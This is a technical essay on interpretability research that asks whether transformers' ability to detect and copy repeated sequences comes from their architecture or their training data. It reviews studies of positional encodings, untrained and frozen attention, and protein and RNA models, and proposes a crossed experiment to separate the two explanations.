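The test for induction heads ran each model on 500 tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 again. A head counted as an induction head if, among the 21 positions from ten before the matching token to ten after it, it attended most to the one immediately after the match. The induction score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the correct token.

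| Factor | Induction heads | Their average induction score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.0010 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0006 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0024 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.0038 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.0055 | 19.8 |

The average score dips at 0.5 and then rises, while the number of heads falls. The product of the two increases at every step, from 0.006 to 0.015, 0.048, 0.057 and 0.072, so a stronger encoding seems to have directed more attention to the right token overall, even though fewer heads qualified. Perplexity hardly changed, so either any effect on copying was too small to matter for ordinary text, or the models made up for it elsewhere.

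All of these scores are very low. A head that spread its attention evenly over the 1,000-token prompt would score about 0.0007, as the untrained network did. Even at 0.0055, tokens in the second copy put only about 1% of their attention on the right place. A head with no real preference has a 1 in 21 chance of favouring the right place, so about seven of the 144 heads would qualify by luck. The six heads that qualified in the model without an encoding are therefore no evidence that it learned to retrieve.

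The design has other limits. Mistry and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and they compared the five models' attention but not their copying accuracy. The factor also affects learning speed, because the position vectors are learned and doubling the factor doubles the effect of any change training makes to them. The model with a factor of 2 might just have learned more by the time training stopped after 4,000 steps.

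Changing the training data and training for longer made a much larger difference. With the normal factor of 1, the same architecture reached an average score of 0.016 after training on a 1-billion-token collection of web text, and 0.05 with a 10-billion-token collection. That is about nine times the score that doubling the encoding achieved on Wikitext-103. These models trained for 10,000 steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of more training, but the scores varied widely even though the encoding was the same.

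### Different encodings on the same copying task

In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, using rotary encoding, ALiBi, Hard-ALiBi or no positional encoding. All four versions learned to copy strings of that length. On longer strings, the models with ALiBi and with no encoding did far better than the one with rotary encoding, and the Hard-ALiBi model remained almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. The choice of encoding therefore strongly affected how well these models copied strings longer than those in training, but not whether they could learn to copy.

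Lookup by content works well on random strings, but *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied strings on which it fails. Suppose a model has to copy 300 b's and has written 200. The last few b's match almost every place in the original, so the next letter is easy to predict, but matching doesn't show when to stop. When Guo and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3.5, a large text model, with its reasoning mode off, one of its answers was 79,984 characters long.

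They then trained small transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of which contained long runs of one letter. The table gives the share of strings of nearly 2,000 letters that each model copied perfectly, including the end marker. At every step, each model received the correct preceding letters as input.

| Encoding | Random letters | Blocks of one letter, averaging 101 | One letter throughout |
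|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Sinusoidal (fixed wave patterns added to the tokens) | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Rotary | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Value rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hard-ALiBi, the best encoding in the 2024 comparison, copied random strings perfectly but failed on most strings with long blocks. An encoding can evidently match short stretches of content very well but still be poor at distinguishing places where the content is the same. The results for a single letter are less precise, because the three rotary models varied widely around their average of 25.7%.

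Rotary encoding and ALiBi have trouble with these strings because they change only the attention weights. If every token in the original has the same content v, the head's output from them is

Σⱼ aⱼ v = v Σⱼ aⱼ

so moving attention from one b to another makes no difference. Position can still affect how much attention goes to something else, such as the start marker, but rounding can erase that information. In a common 16-bit number format, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Guo and colleagues proved that in models without an encoding, and in models that compute ALiBi's penalty step by step, additional b's eventually stop changing the prediction if the network adds up its attention in order and rounds after each addition. A model that reaches the end of a long enough run correctly will then keep writing b's.

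The paper's alternative, value rotation, rotates the content a head attends to instead of the queries and keys. When a head attends entirely to a marker, the angle of its output records the distance from that marker. The rotations of the four heads in the first layer repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 places. A distance of 38, for example, leaves remainders of 3, 3, 5 and 12 when divided by these numbers, and no other distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 leaves the same four. The second layer can then find the corresponding place in the original without comparing letters.

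When Guo and colleagues applied the same four periods to the queries and keys instead, the model copied none of the 2,000-letter strings correctly. Even on random strings, it got only 5% of the letters right, barely better than guessing among 26. The rotary formula may explain why. A head with a period of 5 that favours the token one place back gives the same positional score to the tokens 6, 11 and 16 places back, so it can't single out the previous token. An encoding can therefore make copying very hard to learn, even when every training example rewards it.

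Value rotation would be less useful for finding repeats in proteins. In the copying task, markers show where the original and the copy begin, but a repeated protein segment can start anywhere, so the model has to match content to find it.

### Where length limits come from

The encoding limits the length of string that the model with value rotation can copy. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the model copied 98% of random strings between 2,008 and 5,000 letters long, but fewer than 1% of those with 5,008. It cannot distinguish distances that differ by 5,005, so it should be expected to fail just beyond that length.

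Training length mattered more for the rotary model of Jelassi and colleagues. The formula gives a score at any distance, but training on strings of up to 50 tokens did not prepare the model for the larger angles that longer strings produce. The encoding still had some influence, because the Hard-ALiBi model had the same training and could still copy longer strings. Other parts of the network can also limit the lengths a model handles. The ordinary transformer in *Copy-Paste Language Models* failed on inputs half as long as those in its training, which the paper attributes mainly to the output layer.

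ESM2 failed to retrieve when the copies were about 1,000 residues apart. It uses rotary encoding, and its developers cut longer training sequences to about 1,000 residues, so either the encoding or the training length could explain the failure. Training length seems more likely. A window of 1,024 positions contains 924 pairs of positions 100 apart, but only 24 pairs 1,000 apart, and most proteins are much shorter than the window. ESM2 therefore had very few chances to learn from such distant copies, and the rotary formula doesn't change abruptly at a distance of 1,000.

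Retraining ESM2 with windows of 512 and 2,048 residues would test this. If the limit moved with the window, training length would be the main cause. A simpler test, which needs no retraining, would place two copies close together but number the second as if it stood 1,000 places later. If the model failed to retrieve from the first copy, that would show that the unfamiliar angles are enough to prevent retrieval, even without hundreds of other residues drawing attention away.

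Training could also explain why ESM2 tends to use sources on the longer side of the sequence, measured from the residue being predicted. A residue at position 20 of a 1,000-residue protein has 19 possible sources on its left and 980 on its right, so training would more often reward using sources on the right. Rotary encoding lets the network distinguish left from right, but it doesn't favour the longer side.

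### Does the encoding cause copying?

The evidence suggests that positional encoding makes copying easier and affects its range, but does not cause it. Next-token models learned to copy random strings without any positional encoding when training rewarded copying. In the Hapax experiment, models with the same rotary encoding as the normal ones lost most of their copying when training stopped rewarding it. Masked models need a positional encoding, but they need it for almost everything that depends on order, so this doesn't explain why they learn to copy in particular.

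The RNA results also count against the encoding as the main cause. RiNALMo, which uses rotary encoding, handled reversed complements and failed only on reversed segments whose letters were not exchanged. Rotary encoding provides the difference i − j, which is the same for every matching pair in a direct repeat but varies in a reversed segment. It varies in the same way whether or not the letters are exchanged, so the encoding can't explain why RiNALMo handled one kind of reversed segment and not the other.

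## Is any repeat detection present before training?

The layers and encodings compared so far belonged to trained models, and most of that training rewarded copying. The strongest architectural claim is that untrained networks can already perform the lookup with their random starting parameters. An untrained network would support this claim if its attention heads attended to the right place in a repeated sequence more than expected by chance, even if it copied poorly.

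### What a random head does with identical tokens

An untrained head has no average tendency to match identical tokens, even though it reads the same vector at both places. Developers fill the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, with independent random numbers, so the query and key of one token have no more in common, on average, than those of two different tokens.

A particular head can still favour identical tokens by luck. None of the papers discussed here works out by how much, but the calculation is short. Suppose that the entries of both matrices have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, that queries have d entries, and that the head reads vectors with D entries and a length of √D. The scores between different tokens then have a typical size of σ²D. Call the average score of a token against itself the match bonus. Over many tokens that point in random directions, it is

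bonus = (1/√d) Σᵢⱼ (W_Q)ᵢⱼ (W_K)ᵢⱼ

The sum has d × D terms, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ². The expected bonus is therefore 0, and its typical size is

σ²√(dD) / √d = σ²√D

A typical bonus is 1/√D of a typical score. With GPT-2's usual starting values, σ is 0.02 and D is 768, so a typical score is 0.31, a typical bonus is 0.011 and the ratio is 0.036. A bonus of 0.011 gives an identical token about 1% more attention than another token. Half of all heads have a negative bonus and give an identical token less attention. Among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, even the one with the largest bonus would give it only about 3% more.

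With only twenty amino acids, random variation averages out less, so the bonus in a protein model's first layer would typically be about a fifth the size of a typical score. It would still be as likely to be negative as positive.

An ordinary transformer doesn't favour identical tokens before training, but it would if each head used one matrix for both queries and keys. A token's score against itself would then be the squared length of its query divided by √d, which is always positive. With the same starting values and d = 64, that score would be about 2.5, enough to give an identical token about 12 times as much attention as a different one.

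Even that head would find only the earlier A and not the B after it, because B's position has no clear record of A. In an untrained network, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly, so B's position receives a small share of A mixed with everything else. The random matrices also turn that share into a nearly unrelated vector. *Birth of a Transformer* points out that multiplying a random matrix by any two fixed vectors, one on each side, gives a result close to zero when the vectors have many dimensions.

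### Scores at the start of training

Mistry and colleagues found an average induction score of 0.0007 in GPT-2 small before training, no higher than even attention would give. If attention is spread evenly, a token at position t puts 1/t of its attention on the correct earlier token. These shares sum to about ln 2 over the second copy, and dividing by the prompt's 1,000 tokens gives 0.0007. Only four of the model's 144 heads counted as induction heads, fewer than the seven expected by chance.

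This measurement can't detect a bonus as small as the calculation allows, because 3% more attention would raise the score only from 0.00069 to 0.00071. But it rules out any sizeable preference, especially since the average covers only heads selected for favouring the right place.

In the two models trained on web text, the average score fell from this starting point to 0.0002 and 0.0003 after 500 steps, then rose to 0.008 and 0.03 by step 1,000. The heads may first have learned to favour recent tokens, which would lower the score because the correct token is 499 places back.

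Untrained transformers do have other strong biases. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random sequences to an untrained GPT-2-style model, which predicted one token 58.5 times as often as expected by chance. Which token it favours depends on the random seed, and the bias arises because the network turns very different inputs into similar vectors. Repeat detection is different because it requires the prediction to depend on what the input contains.

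### Supplying half of the circuit

An untrained head might match repeats if something else supplied the record of previous tokens. Şahin and colleagues tested this with their normal 1-billion-parameter model. After 5,000 training steps, layer 4 had a strong previous-token head, but neither that layer nor any earlier one had strong induction heads. They inserted this layer's output into the same model at its random starting parameters and measured the untrained heads in the later layers.

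The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, which is a small effect. The best head still put only about an eighth of its attention on the right token, whereas twelve heads in the trained model exceeded 0.8. An induction head must also make the token it attends to more likely to be predicted. An untrained head would not do this even with perfect attention, because the vector it writes is essentially random.

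The starting score of 0.076 also needs an explanation. If each copy had 25 tokens, as in the copying test that Şahin and colleagues used elsewhere, attention spread evenly across the available tokens would score about 0.028. The right token would then always be 24 places back, so a head that preferred that distance would score well without matching anything. Rotary encoding can give a random head such a preference, and the inserted output could strengthen it. That output also carries everything else the first layers had learned, so the rise can't be attributed to previous-token information alone. Varying the distance between the copies in the same test would help distinguish matching from a preference for one distance.

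Which heads responded is more interesting than how high they scored. The three with the highest scores after the insertion were all among the top five at the end of normal training. If all of the roughly 90 later heads had been equally likely to respond, the chance of this would be about one in 10,000. But if only heads in the next layer or two were ever likely to respond or to become induction heads, the chance would be higher, about 2% with 16 candidates. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the final Hapax model, which started from the same parameters, also responded.

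This suggests that chance differences between random heads help decide which of them become induction heads. Training strengthens whatever already helps a little, so a head with a slightly favourable query-key matrix may become an induction head sooner. The evidence comes from a single random seed, and it doesn't show that the network needs such a head start to copy. When Şahin and colleagues reset induction heads to new random values in smaller models, new ones kept forming.

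### Training around frozen parts

A frozen random network can perform a lookup if the parts around it are trainable. Zhong and Andreas used two-layer transformers of width 1,024. Each input listed up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by a question about the value of one marker. With the inner layers frozen, training only the token vectors, position vectors and output layer gave 100% accuracy. The attention patterns resembled those of a trained model: values attended to their markers in the first layer, and the question attended to the right value in the second.

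Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze less of the network. In their Frozen-QK model, only the query and key matrices kept their random starting values. In another model, MixiT, they fixed the attention weights at random, so every input got the same attention pattern. They tested both models on a similar list of up to 30 pairs.

| Model | What training could change | Retrieval accuracy |
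|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Andreas | Output layer | 17.7% |
| Zhong and Andreas | Token vectors and output layer | 98.5% |
| Zhong and Andreas | Token and position vectors | 100% |
| Frozen-QK (Dong and colleagues) | Everything except the query and key matrices | 97.0% |
| MixiT (Dong and colleagues) | Everything except the attention pattern | 11.2% |

The first row comes closest to testing an untrained network, because the token vectors, position vectors and inner layers were all random. If these layers already performed the lookup, a trained output layer should have been able to read out the answer. But the network was only as accurate as a simple model in which each position adds up all the earlier tokens. Always naming the most common value in the list would score about 17%, so there is no sign of a lookup in this network.

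MixiT shows that the attention pattern has to depend on the input. Training could change every part of MixiT except the attention pattern, but it did no better than picking a value from the list at random, which would be right about 13% of the time.

Frozen query and key matrices don't have this limitation, because training can change the vectors that enter them. For example, a frozen query-key matrix with 1 and −1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere scores (1, 0) against itself at +1 and (0, 1) against itself at −1, so its average match bonus is 0. Training can still move token vectors towards the direction with the positive score. A random head with 64-entry queries has 64 such directions and 64 with negative scores, so many tokens can move towards positive scores and remain distinct.

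Zhong and Andreas set an easier task in this respect. They used one token for a marker in the list and a different token for the same marker in the question, so training could choose the two tokens' vectors separately to suit the random matrices. The network therefore learned which tokens belong together and never had to recognise a literal repeat. Dong and colleagues used the same token in both places, so Frozen-QK is the better evidence about repeats.

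Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers have a "built-in inductive bias towards forming specialized circuits". This is reasonable if it means that the circuit is easy to learn, but not if it means that the circuit exists before training. Every training example in these retrieval tasks rewarded a lookup, and Zhong and Andreas used 10 million examples. Neither group tested retrieval after training on data that didn't reward lookups.

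Frozen-QK also did fairly well on ordinary text. On a collection of educational web pages, its loss was 3.16 per token, compared with 3.05 for the standard transformer and 4.08 for MixiT. Copying also helps predict real text, so this result has the same limitation.

Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of the preceding tokens, within a bounded range of inputs. Their theorem sets no limit on the layer's size, so it is compatible with the earlier proof by Sanford and colleagues that one layer can't perform the lookup unless it is very large. The theorem concerns what a transformer can represent, which is the weakest of the architectural claims.

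### Why the lookup is easy to learn

Even if the lookup isn't present before training, the architecture could make it easy to learn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyses a simplified transformer with two attention layers of one head each. The input lists N items, each followed by its label, then repeats one item, and the network has to predict that item's label.

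The network has 28D² parameters, where D is the number of entries in each item's vector. That is more than 100,000 when D is 64. Yet the paper proves that training changes the parameters along only 19 dimensions of this space, whatever D is. The proof assumes that all parameters start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible inputs, and that rotating all the item vectors together leaves their distribution unchanged.

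The last assumption does most of the work. If the data look the same after every rotation, an update can't favour one direction over another. A matrix that compares items can then only become a multiple of the identity matrix, βI, which gives items a and b a score of

aᵀ(βI)b = β(a·b)

If β is positive, this score is highest when the two items are the same. A general test for sameness therefore needs just one adjustable number, and the network doesn't have to learn the test separately for each item.

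Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in training:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches it
- γ turns the retrieved label into the prediction

When training could change only these three, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner. An ordinary two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks, trained on a similar task, ended up with the same simple pattern in its matrices, apart from some noise.

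All three numbers start at zero, so this network has no lookup before training. It also wouldn't form one if the final label were unrelated to the list. The average update to γ would then be zero, and α and β can't grow while γ is zero because nothing they retrieve affects the prediction. But this simplified network has nothing else to learn, so it can't show whether a lookup might form as a by-product of learning something else.

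The paper also calculates how long learning takes when only these three numbers can change. Among other simplifications, it assumes that all the vectors are perpendicular and that the question is always about the last pair. γ grows first, after a time proportional to N, followed by β and then α, after times proportional to N². When N is large, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make learning take about four times as long.

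The reason is that two weak signals multiply. Untrained attention averages everything in the list, so the right label makes up about 1/(2N) of the result, which is enough for γ to start growing. β depends on the right label's position having a record of its item, which the untrained first layer supplies at a strength of only about 1/N. The resulting exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured in full transformers.

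The untrained architecture of a next-token model provides a weak record of which label belongs to which item. When items and labels alternate, the fifteenth item's label is the thirtieth token, so with even attention it receives 1/30 of that item. The next label receives only 1/32, because it averages over two more tokens. The difference is tiny, but it favours the right label, and training can build on it. A masked model has no such difference, because every position receives the same average of the whole input.

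## Which experiment would separate the two explanations?

When Şahin and colleagues and Aoyama and colleagues removed the reward for copying, they also penalized it. The comparisons between architectures have the opposite problem, since they all used data that rewarded copying. A decisive experiment would vary the data and the architecture together and include a training set on which copying neither helps nor hurts.

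### A crossed design

The experiment would train seven kinds of next-token network from scratch:

- three transformers, with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no positional encoding
- an LSTM
- a state-space model such as Mamba
- a convolutional network like CARP that sees only earlier tokens
- a hybrid, in which attention replaces two of the state-space model's layers

Each network would have six layers, about 30 million parameters, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and inputs of 256 tokens. Six layers should be enough, since Armeni and colleagues found that a 6-layer transformer was sensitive to the order of a repeated list but a 3-layer one was not. Six layers like CARP's would also let the convolutional network reach 252 tokens back, almost the whole input.

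Each of the seven networks would train on four corpora that differ in how much repetition they contain, with five random seeds for each combination. That makes 7 × 4 × 5 = 140 runs.

Five seeds are too few to show that a lookup never appears. If one appeared in 20% of runs on average, there would be a 33% chance of seeing none in five runs, but only about a 1% chance of seeing none in 20. Each of the three transformers therefore needs 15 more runs on the neutral corpus, which adds 45 runs. A test with planted patterns adds 60, and trying five learning rates for each architecture adds 35, bringing the total to 280.

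The experiment needs only a modest amount of compute. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained transformers with 127 million parameters on 141 million tokens in about 40 minutes each on a single GPU. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so a run with 30 million parameters and 1 billion tokens should take about 67 minutes, and all 280 runs about 310 GPU-hours. Even if slow LSTMs and inefficient small models tripled that, the total would stay below 1,000 GPU-hours.

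### Building a neutral corpus

To build the neutral corpus, start with a table T of how often each token follows each other token in real text. Then generate every input by drawing each token from the table, so that

P(next token is b | everything so far) = T(current token, b)

The result has the same token and pair frequencies as the text, on average, but nothing in it is specific to one input. When a token recurs, knowing what followed it earlier doesn't help predict the next token any better than the table already does. In the formula for the copying reward, r equals q for every token, so the reward is zero.

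Aoyama and colleagues used such a table for their artificial text but imposed repetition rates on top of it. Their generator also prevented any token from occurring twice in the first half of an input, which alone teaches a model that tokens don't recur. Without those rules, the generator would produce a neutral corpus in which tokens repeat at chance level.

Copying would still improve predictions for a short time, until the network had learned the table. Suppose ten tokens are equally likely to follow A. Predicting the token that followed A earlier would then be right 10% of the time, while a network that knows only overall frequencies might give that token a probability of 0.1%. Starting with a brief phase of two-token inputs would remove this temporary benefit, because the network can learn the table from them but has nothing to copy.

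A table of pairs also makes attention unnecessary, since the next token depends only on the current one. Retrieval could hardly arise as a by-product of other learning if attention had nothing else to learn. One remedy is to sort the tokens into 50 classes and use 50 tables, choosing the table by the class of the token before the current one. The network would then need information about the previous token, which is one of the two parts of a lookup, for a reason unrelated to copying. Real three-token frequencies would be less suitable, because most pairs have very few recorded continuations, so the generator would often reproduce whole passages of its source.

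### Why a corpus without repeats is a poor baseline

A corpus with no repeated pairs, which might seem a more natural baseline, is hard to build. Only 16 pairs of nucleotides exist, so every RNA of 18 or more letters repeats one. Every protein of 402 or more letters also repeats a pair. With a large vocabulary, one can redraw any token that would complete an earlier pair, but this changes the pair frequencies. If "of the" makes up 1% of pairs, it should appear two or three times in 256 tokens, but the rule allows it only once.

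Training on such a corpus also penalizes copying, as Hapax does. The corpus is still worth including as a contrast, but it can't serve as the condition in which copying is neither rewarded nor penalized.

For the two corpora with useful repeats, when a token recurs, the generator would sometimes copy the ten tokens that followed it before. Those tokens originally came from the table, so token and pair frequencies would hardly change. Copied tokens could make up 3% of the natural-rate corpus and 6% of the doubled one. The natural rate of 3% lies between the rates for real text, which are 1% in inputs of 64 tokens and 6% in inputs of 1,024.

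Aoyama and colleagues estimate that a pair table from natural text leaves about 6.2 bits of uncertainty per token, or 4.3 in the units of the loss. Perfect copying would therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.03 × 4.3 = 0.13 per token at the natural rate and 0.26 at the doubled rate. Both reductions are well above the roughly 0.02 at which copying seemed to become worth learning in their artificial text.

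### What each explanation predicts

The table groups the hybrid with the transformers, because it also contains attention.

| Corpus | Networks | Training data decide | Transformers learn the lookup easily | Transformers retrieve without a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | With attention | Learn to avoid copying | Learn to avoid copying early | Copy at first, then stop |
| No repeats | Without attention | Learn to avoid copying | Avoid it late or not at all | Never copy |
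| Neutral | With attention | No copying | No copying | Copying |
| Neutral | Without attention | No copying | No copying | No copying |
| Natural rate | With attention | Copying | Copying early in training | Copying |
| Natural rate | Without attention | Copying, about as early | Copying late or not at all | Little or no copying |
| Doubled rate | With attention | Earlier and better copying | Slightly earlier copying | Same as at the natural rate |
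| Doubled rate | Without attention | Same gain as with attention | Some copying, still later | Little or no copying |

Training transformers on the neutral corpus tests whether they learn retrieval when it isn't rewarded. If only some of them copied, that would suggest the positional encoding made the difference. Training networks without attention on the natural-rate corpus shows how much easier the lookup is for transformers.

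### Measures and controls

The main measure should be accuracy on a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once, scored from the fourth token of the second copy. A model that merely favours recent tokens would be right about 1 time in 64, so chance accuracy is 1.6% rather than 0.01%. Shuffling the second copy would identify such a model, because its accuracy would stay the same.

Accuracy can also miss weak retrieval. Aoyama and colleagues point out that it doesn't change when the right token moves from last place to second. In their example run, the right token's rank improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score, and accuracy rose slightly later. The experiment should therefore measure the probability of the right token as well as accuracy.

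The prefix-matching score applies only to networks with attention, and it doesn't show how much a model relies on a head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, disabled the strongest induction head in each layer of models with 130 million parameters. Models trained only on natural text lost 22.6% of their score on a set of short in-context tasks. Models whose training text also included short copied strings lost only 4.9%, although the strings had increased induction-head activity. Disabling heads and measuring copying again would show how much each model relies on them.

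One can find the time of onset by fitting three straight lines to the learning curve and taking the first bend, as Aoyama and colleagues did. Their formula predicts that, with 64 inputs per update, induction heads begin to form after about 4,000 updates in a transformer trained on ordinary text. A run of 1 billion tokens has 61,000 updates, which leaves time for models that form induction heads more slowly.

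The comparison should use the strongest head in each model rather than the same head in every model. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random network three times on English, changing only the token vectors, the tokenizer and the order of the data. No head became an induction head in more than one run. This also weakens Şahin and colleagues' suggestion that a head's random starting values affect what it becomes, although new token vectors change what each head responds to.

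Three quantities need to be equal:

- **Supervised tokens.** Every model should have equally many tokens in its loss. If one version leaves some out, the others should leave out as many at random.
- **Parameters.** Adjusting the widths can bring all seven networks to about 30 million.
- **Memory.** In the 128-token test, a transformer of width 512 stores 2 × 6 × 512 × 128 = 786,432 numbers. A state-space model with six layers of 1,024 channels stores exactly as many if it keeps 128 numbers per channel.

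An LSTM can't have that much memory without far more parameters. But 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 carry only about 850 bits, which fit in 27 32-bit numbers, so a lack of memory wouldn't explain a failure.

### Planting unnatural patterns

The most telling test is to reward a kind of copying that ordinary text rarely contains, then see what else the model learns. Give every token a fixed partner, written here as the same letter in lower case. The generator can then plant four kinds of copy:

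| Kind | Example | Does exact forward copying pay during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, same tokens | K R D W … K R D W | Yes |
| Reversed, same tokens | K R D W … W D R K | No, it gives wrong answers |
| Forward, partner tokens | K R D W … k r d w | Neutral |
| Reversed, partner tokens | K R D W … w d r k | Neutral |

Each model would be trained on only one kind and tested on all four. The four training sets would contain the same number of copies, with the same share of copies following the rule. The length of the copies and the gap between them should vary, or a model could succeed by reading from a fixed distance. With three architectures (a transformer, a state-space model and the hybrid) and five seeds, the experiment would take the 60 runs counted above.

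If training data determines what a model retrieves, each model should succeed only on the kind of repeat it was trained on, as RiNALMo retrieved from reversed complements but not from plain reversals. If the architecture favours ordinary copying, models should also complete exact forward copies, even though training never rewarded this.

The partner tokens matter because plain reversal has the same flaw as Hapax. In K R D W … W D R K, a forward lookup at the second D predicts W, but the right answer is R. A model trained on such strings has a reason to avoid forward copying, so the absence of forward copying would be weak evidence. With partner tokens, the second segment shares no tokens with the first, so an exact lookup finds no match there. If forward copying appeared after training on reversed partner copies, that would be the strongest evidence for the architectural explanation. It would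 be weaker evidence after training on forward partner copies, because the model would already have learned to align two segments in the same direction.

The same runs also show how quickly the model learns each direction. In theory, neither direction is simpler. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit for reversed copying that uses the same previous-token head as the forward circuit. Its second head matches the token itself and copies the stored record of the token before it, which is the reverse of what the second head does in forward copying. The paper also proves that the two directions are equally easy to express in a simplified programming language used to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs.

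Public Llama and Qwen models were nevertheless better at forward copying. Fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task largely removed the difference, even on strings up to twice as long as those in the fine-tuning data. This suggests the preference came from the original training data. But the model had previous-token heads before fine-tuning, and the accuracies cover only runs that had fully learned the training examples, so the results don't show whether a transformer trained from scratch would learn forward copying sooner.

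Comparisons of learning speed should keep the tokens the same and change only the direction. Partner copies require a network to learn 5,000 separate pairings, whereas a general test for sameness may need only one adjustable number. A delay in learning partner copies would therefore be consistent with both explanations.

### The closest studies so far

Sabry and Belz ran an experiment similar to the planted-pattern test. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the Pile and inserted sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in forward or reversed order. At first, half of the natural passages were accompanied by one of these sequences, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

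Heads for reversed copying barely formed. No head put more than about 4% of its attention on the position that reversed copying requires, even in models that saw only reversed strings. Forward copying helped the models predict natural text throughout training, so their ordinary induction heads did not form without an incentive from the data.

Lack of reward may not explain the missing reversed heads. On average, a quarter of the passages came with a string, and each string had 20 predictable tokens. Passages had at most 1,024 tokens, so reversed copying could help predict at least 0.5% of all tokens. It could reduce the loss on each of these by about 10, because random tokens are so hard to guess, which averages to about 0.05 per token overall. That is more than the 0.02 that seemed sufficient for forward copying, so reversed copying may be harder for transformers. But the reward had vanished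 by the time Sabry and Belz looked for the heads, they looked only at forward copies, and they did not test whether the models could complete a reversed string.

Fittschen and colleagues came closer to a neutral corpus. They trained the same transformer architecture on natural language, on English with every word replaced by its part of speech, or on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of 64 kinds of brackets. Every bracket must eventually close, but brackets of different kinds may cross. The same brackets recur constantly, but what followed a bracket earlier is little help in predicting what follows it now.

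The models trained on language or parts of speech formed induction heads, while those trained on brackets formed none. When Fittschen and colleagues then trained the bracket models on English, induction heads appeared no earlier than in a new network. This fits the training-data explanation, and the bracket language had structure for the transformer to learn. But the bracket language differs from English in many ways besides its repeats. Fittschen and colleagues also measured attention on random strings without reporting how accurately the bracket models copied them.

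No published study appears to have retrained a protein, RNA or DNA model on data with the repeats removed. RNA would be a good place to start, because the smaller RiNALMo, with 33.5 million parameters, already completes direct repeats, according to Kantroo and colleagues. One could retrain it once with plain reversed segments added to its training sequences, and separately with one arm of each long hairpin replaced by an arm from another RNA. If the training data explain which repeats a model detects, the first model should learn to retrieve from reversed segments and the second should stop retrieving from reversed complements.

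### Why the answer can't be a percentage

It is tempting to ask what share of retrieval comes from the data and what share from the architecture. Suppose that the experiment gave these accuracies:

| | Neutral data | Data with useful repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1% | 5% |
| Transformer | 1% | 95% |

Changing both the data and the architecture, from the top left to the bottom right, raises accuracy by 94 points. Changing the data first adds 4 points and the architecture then adds 90, whereas changing the architecture first adds nothing and the data then add all 94. Neither order is more correct, because 90 of the 94 points require both changes.

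Analysis of variance, the usual statistical method for dividing up such effects, doesn't solve the problem. It splits the variation in outcomes into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction. With equally many models in each cell, average accuracy is 50% with useful repeats and 1% without. The data therefore account for (49/2)² ≈ 600 of a total variance of about 1,613, or 37%. The same four accuracies give very different shares if the sample contains a different mix of models:

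| Models in the sample | Data | Architecture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many in each cell | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% trained with useful repeats | 11% | 80% | 9% |
| 90% transformers | 83% | 8% | 8% |

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted in 2006). As *Diversity and its causes* quotes him, how variation divides between the two depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". If genes account for much of the variation in one population, that doesn't show they would matter as much in another. Likewise, in a survey of public language models, architecture would account for most of the variation in copying, simply because nearly all of them trained on text full of repeats.

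Interactions this large do occur inside transformers. Fittschen and colleagues moved parts of a model trained on English into a new, randomly initialized network and measured how much of the original model's advantage each part preserved. The first layer alone preserved 14%, and six previous-token and induction heads alone preserved 15%. Together they preserved 79%, which is 50 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects.

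Differences between individual cells still have a clear meaning. In the example, useful repeats raise a transformer's accuracy by 94 points and a convolutional network's by 4, however many models of each kind the experiment includes.
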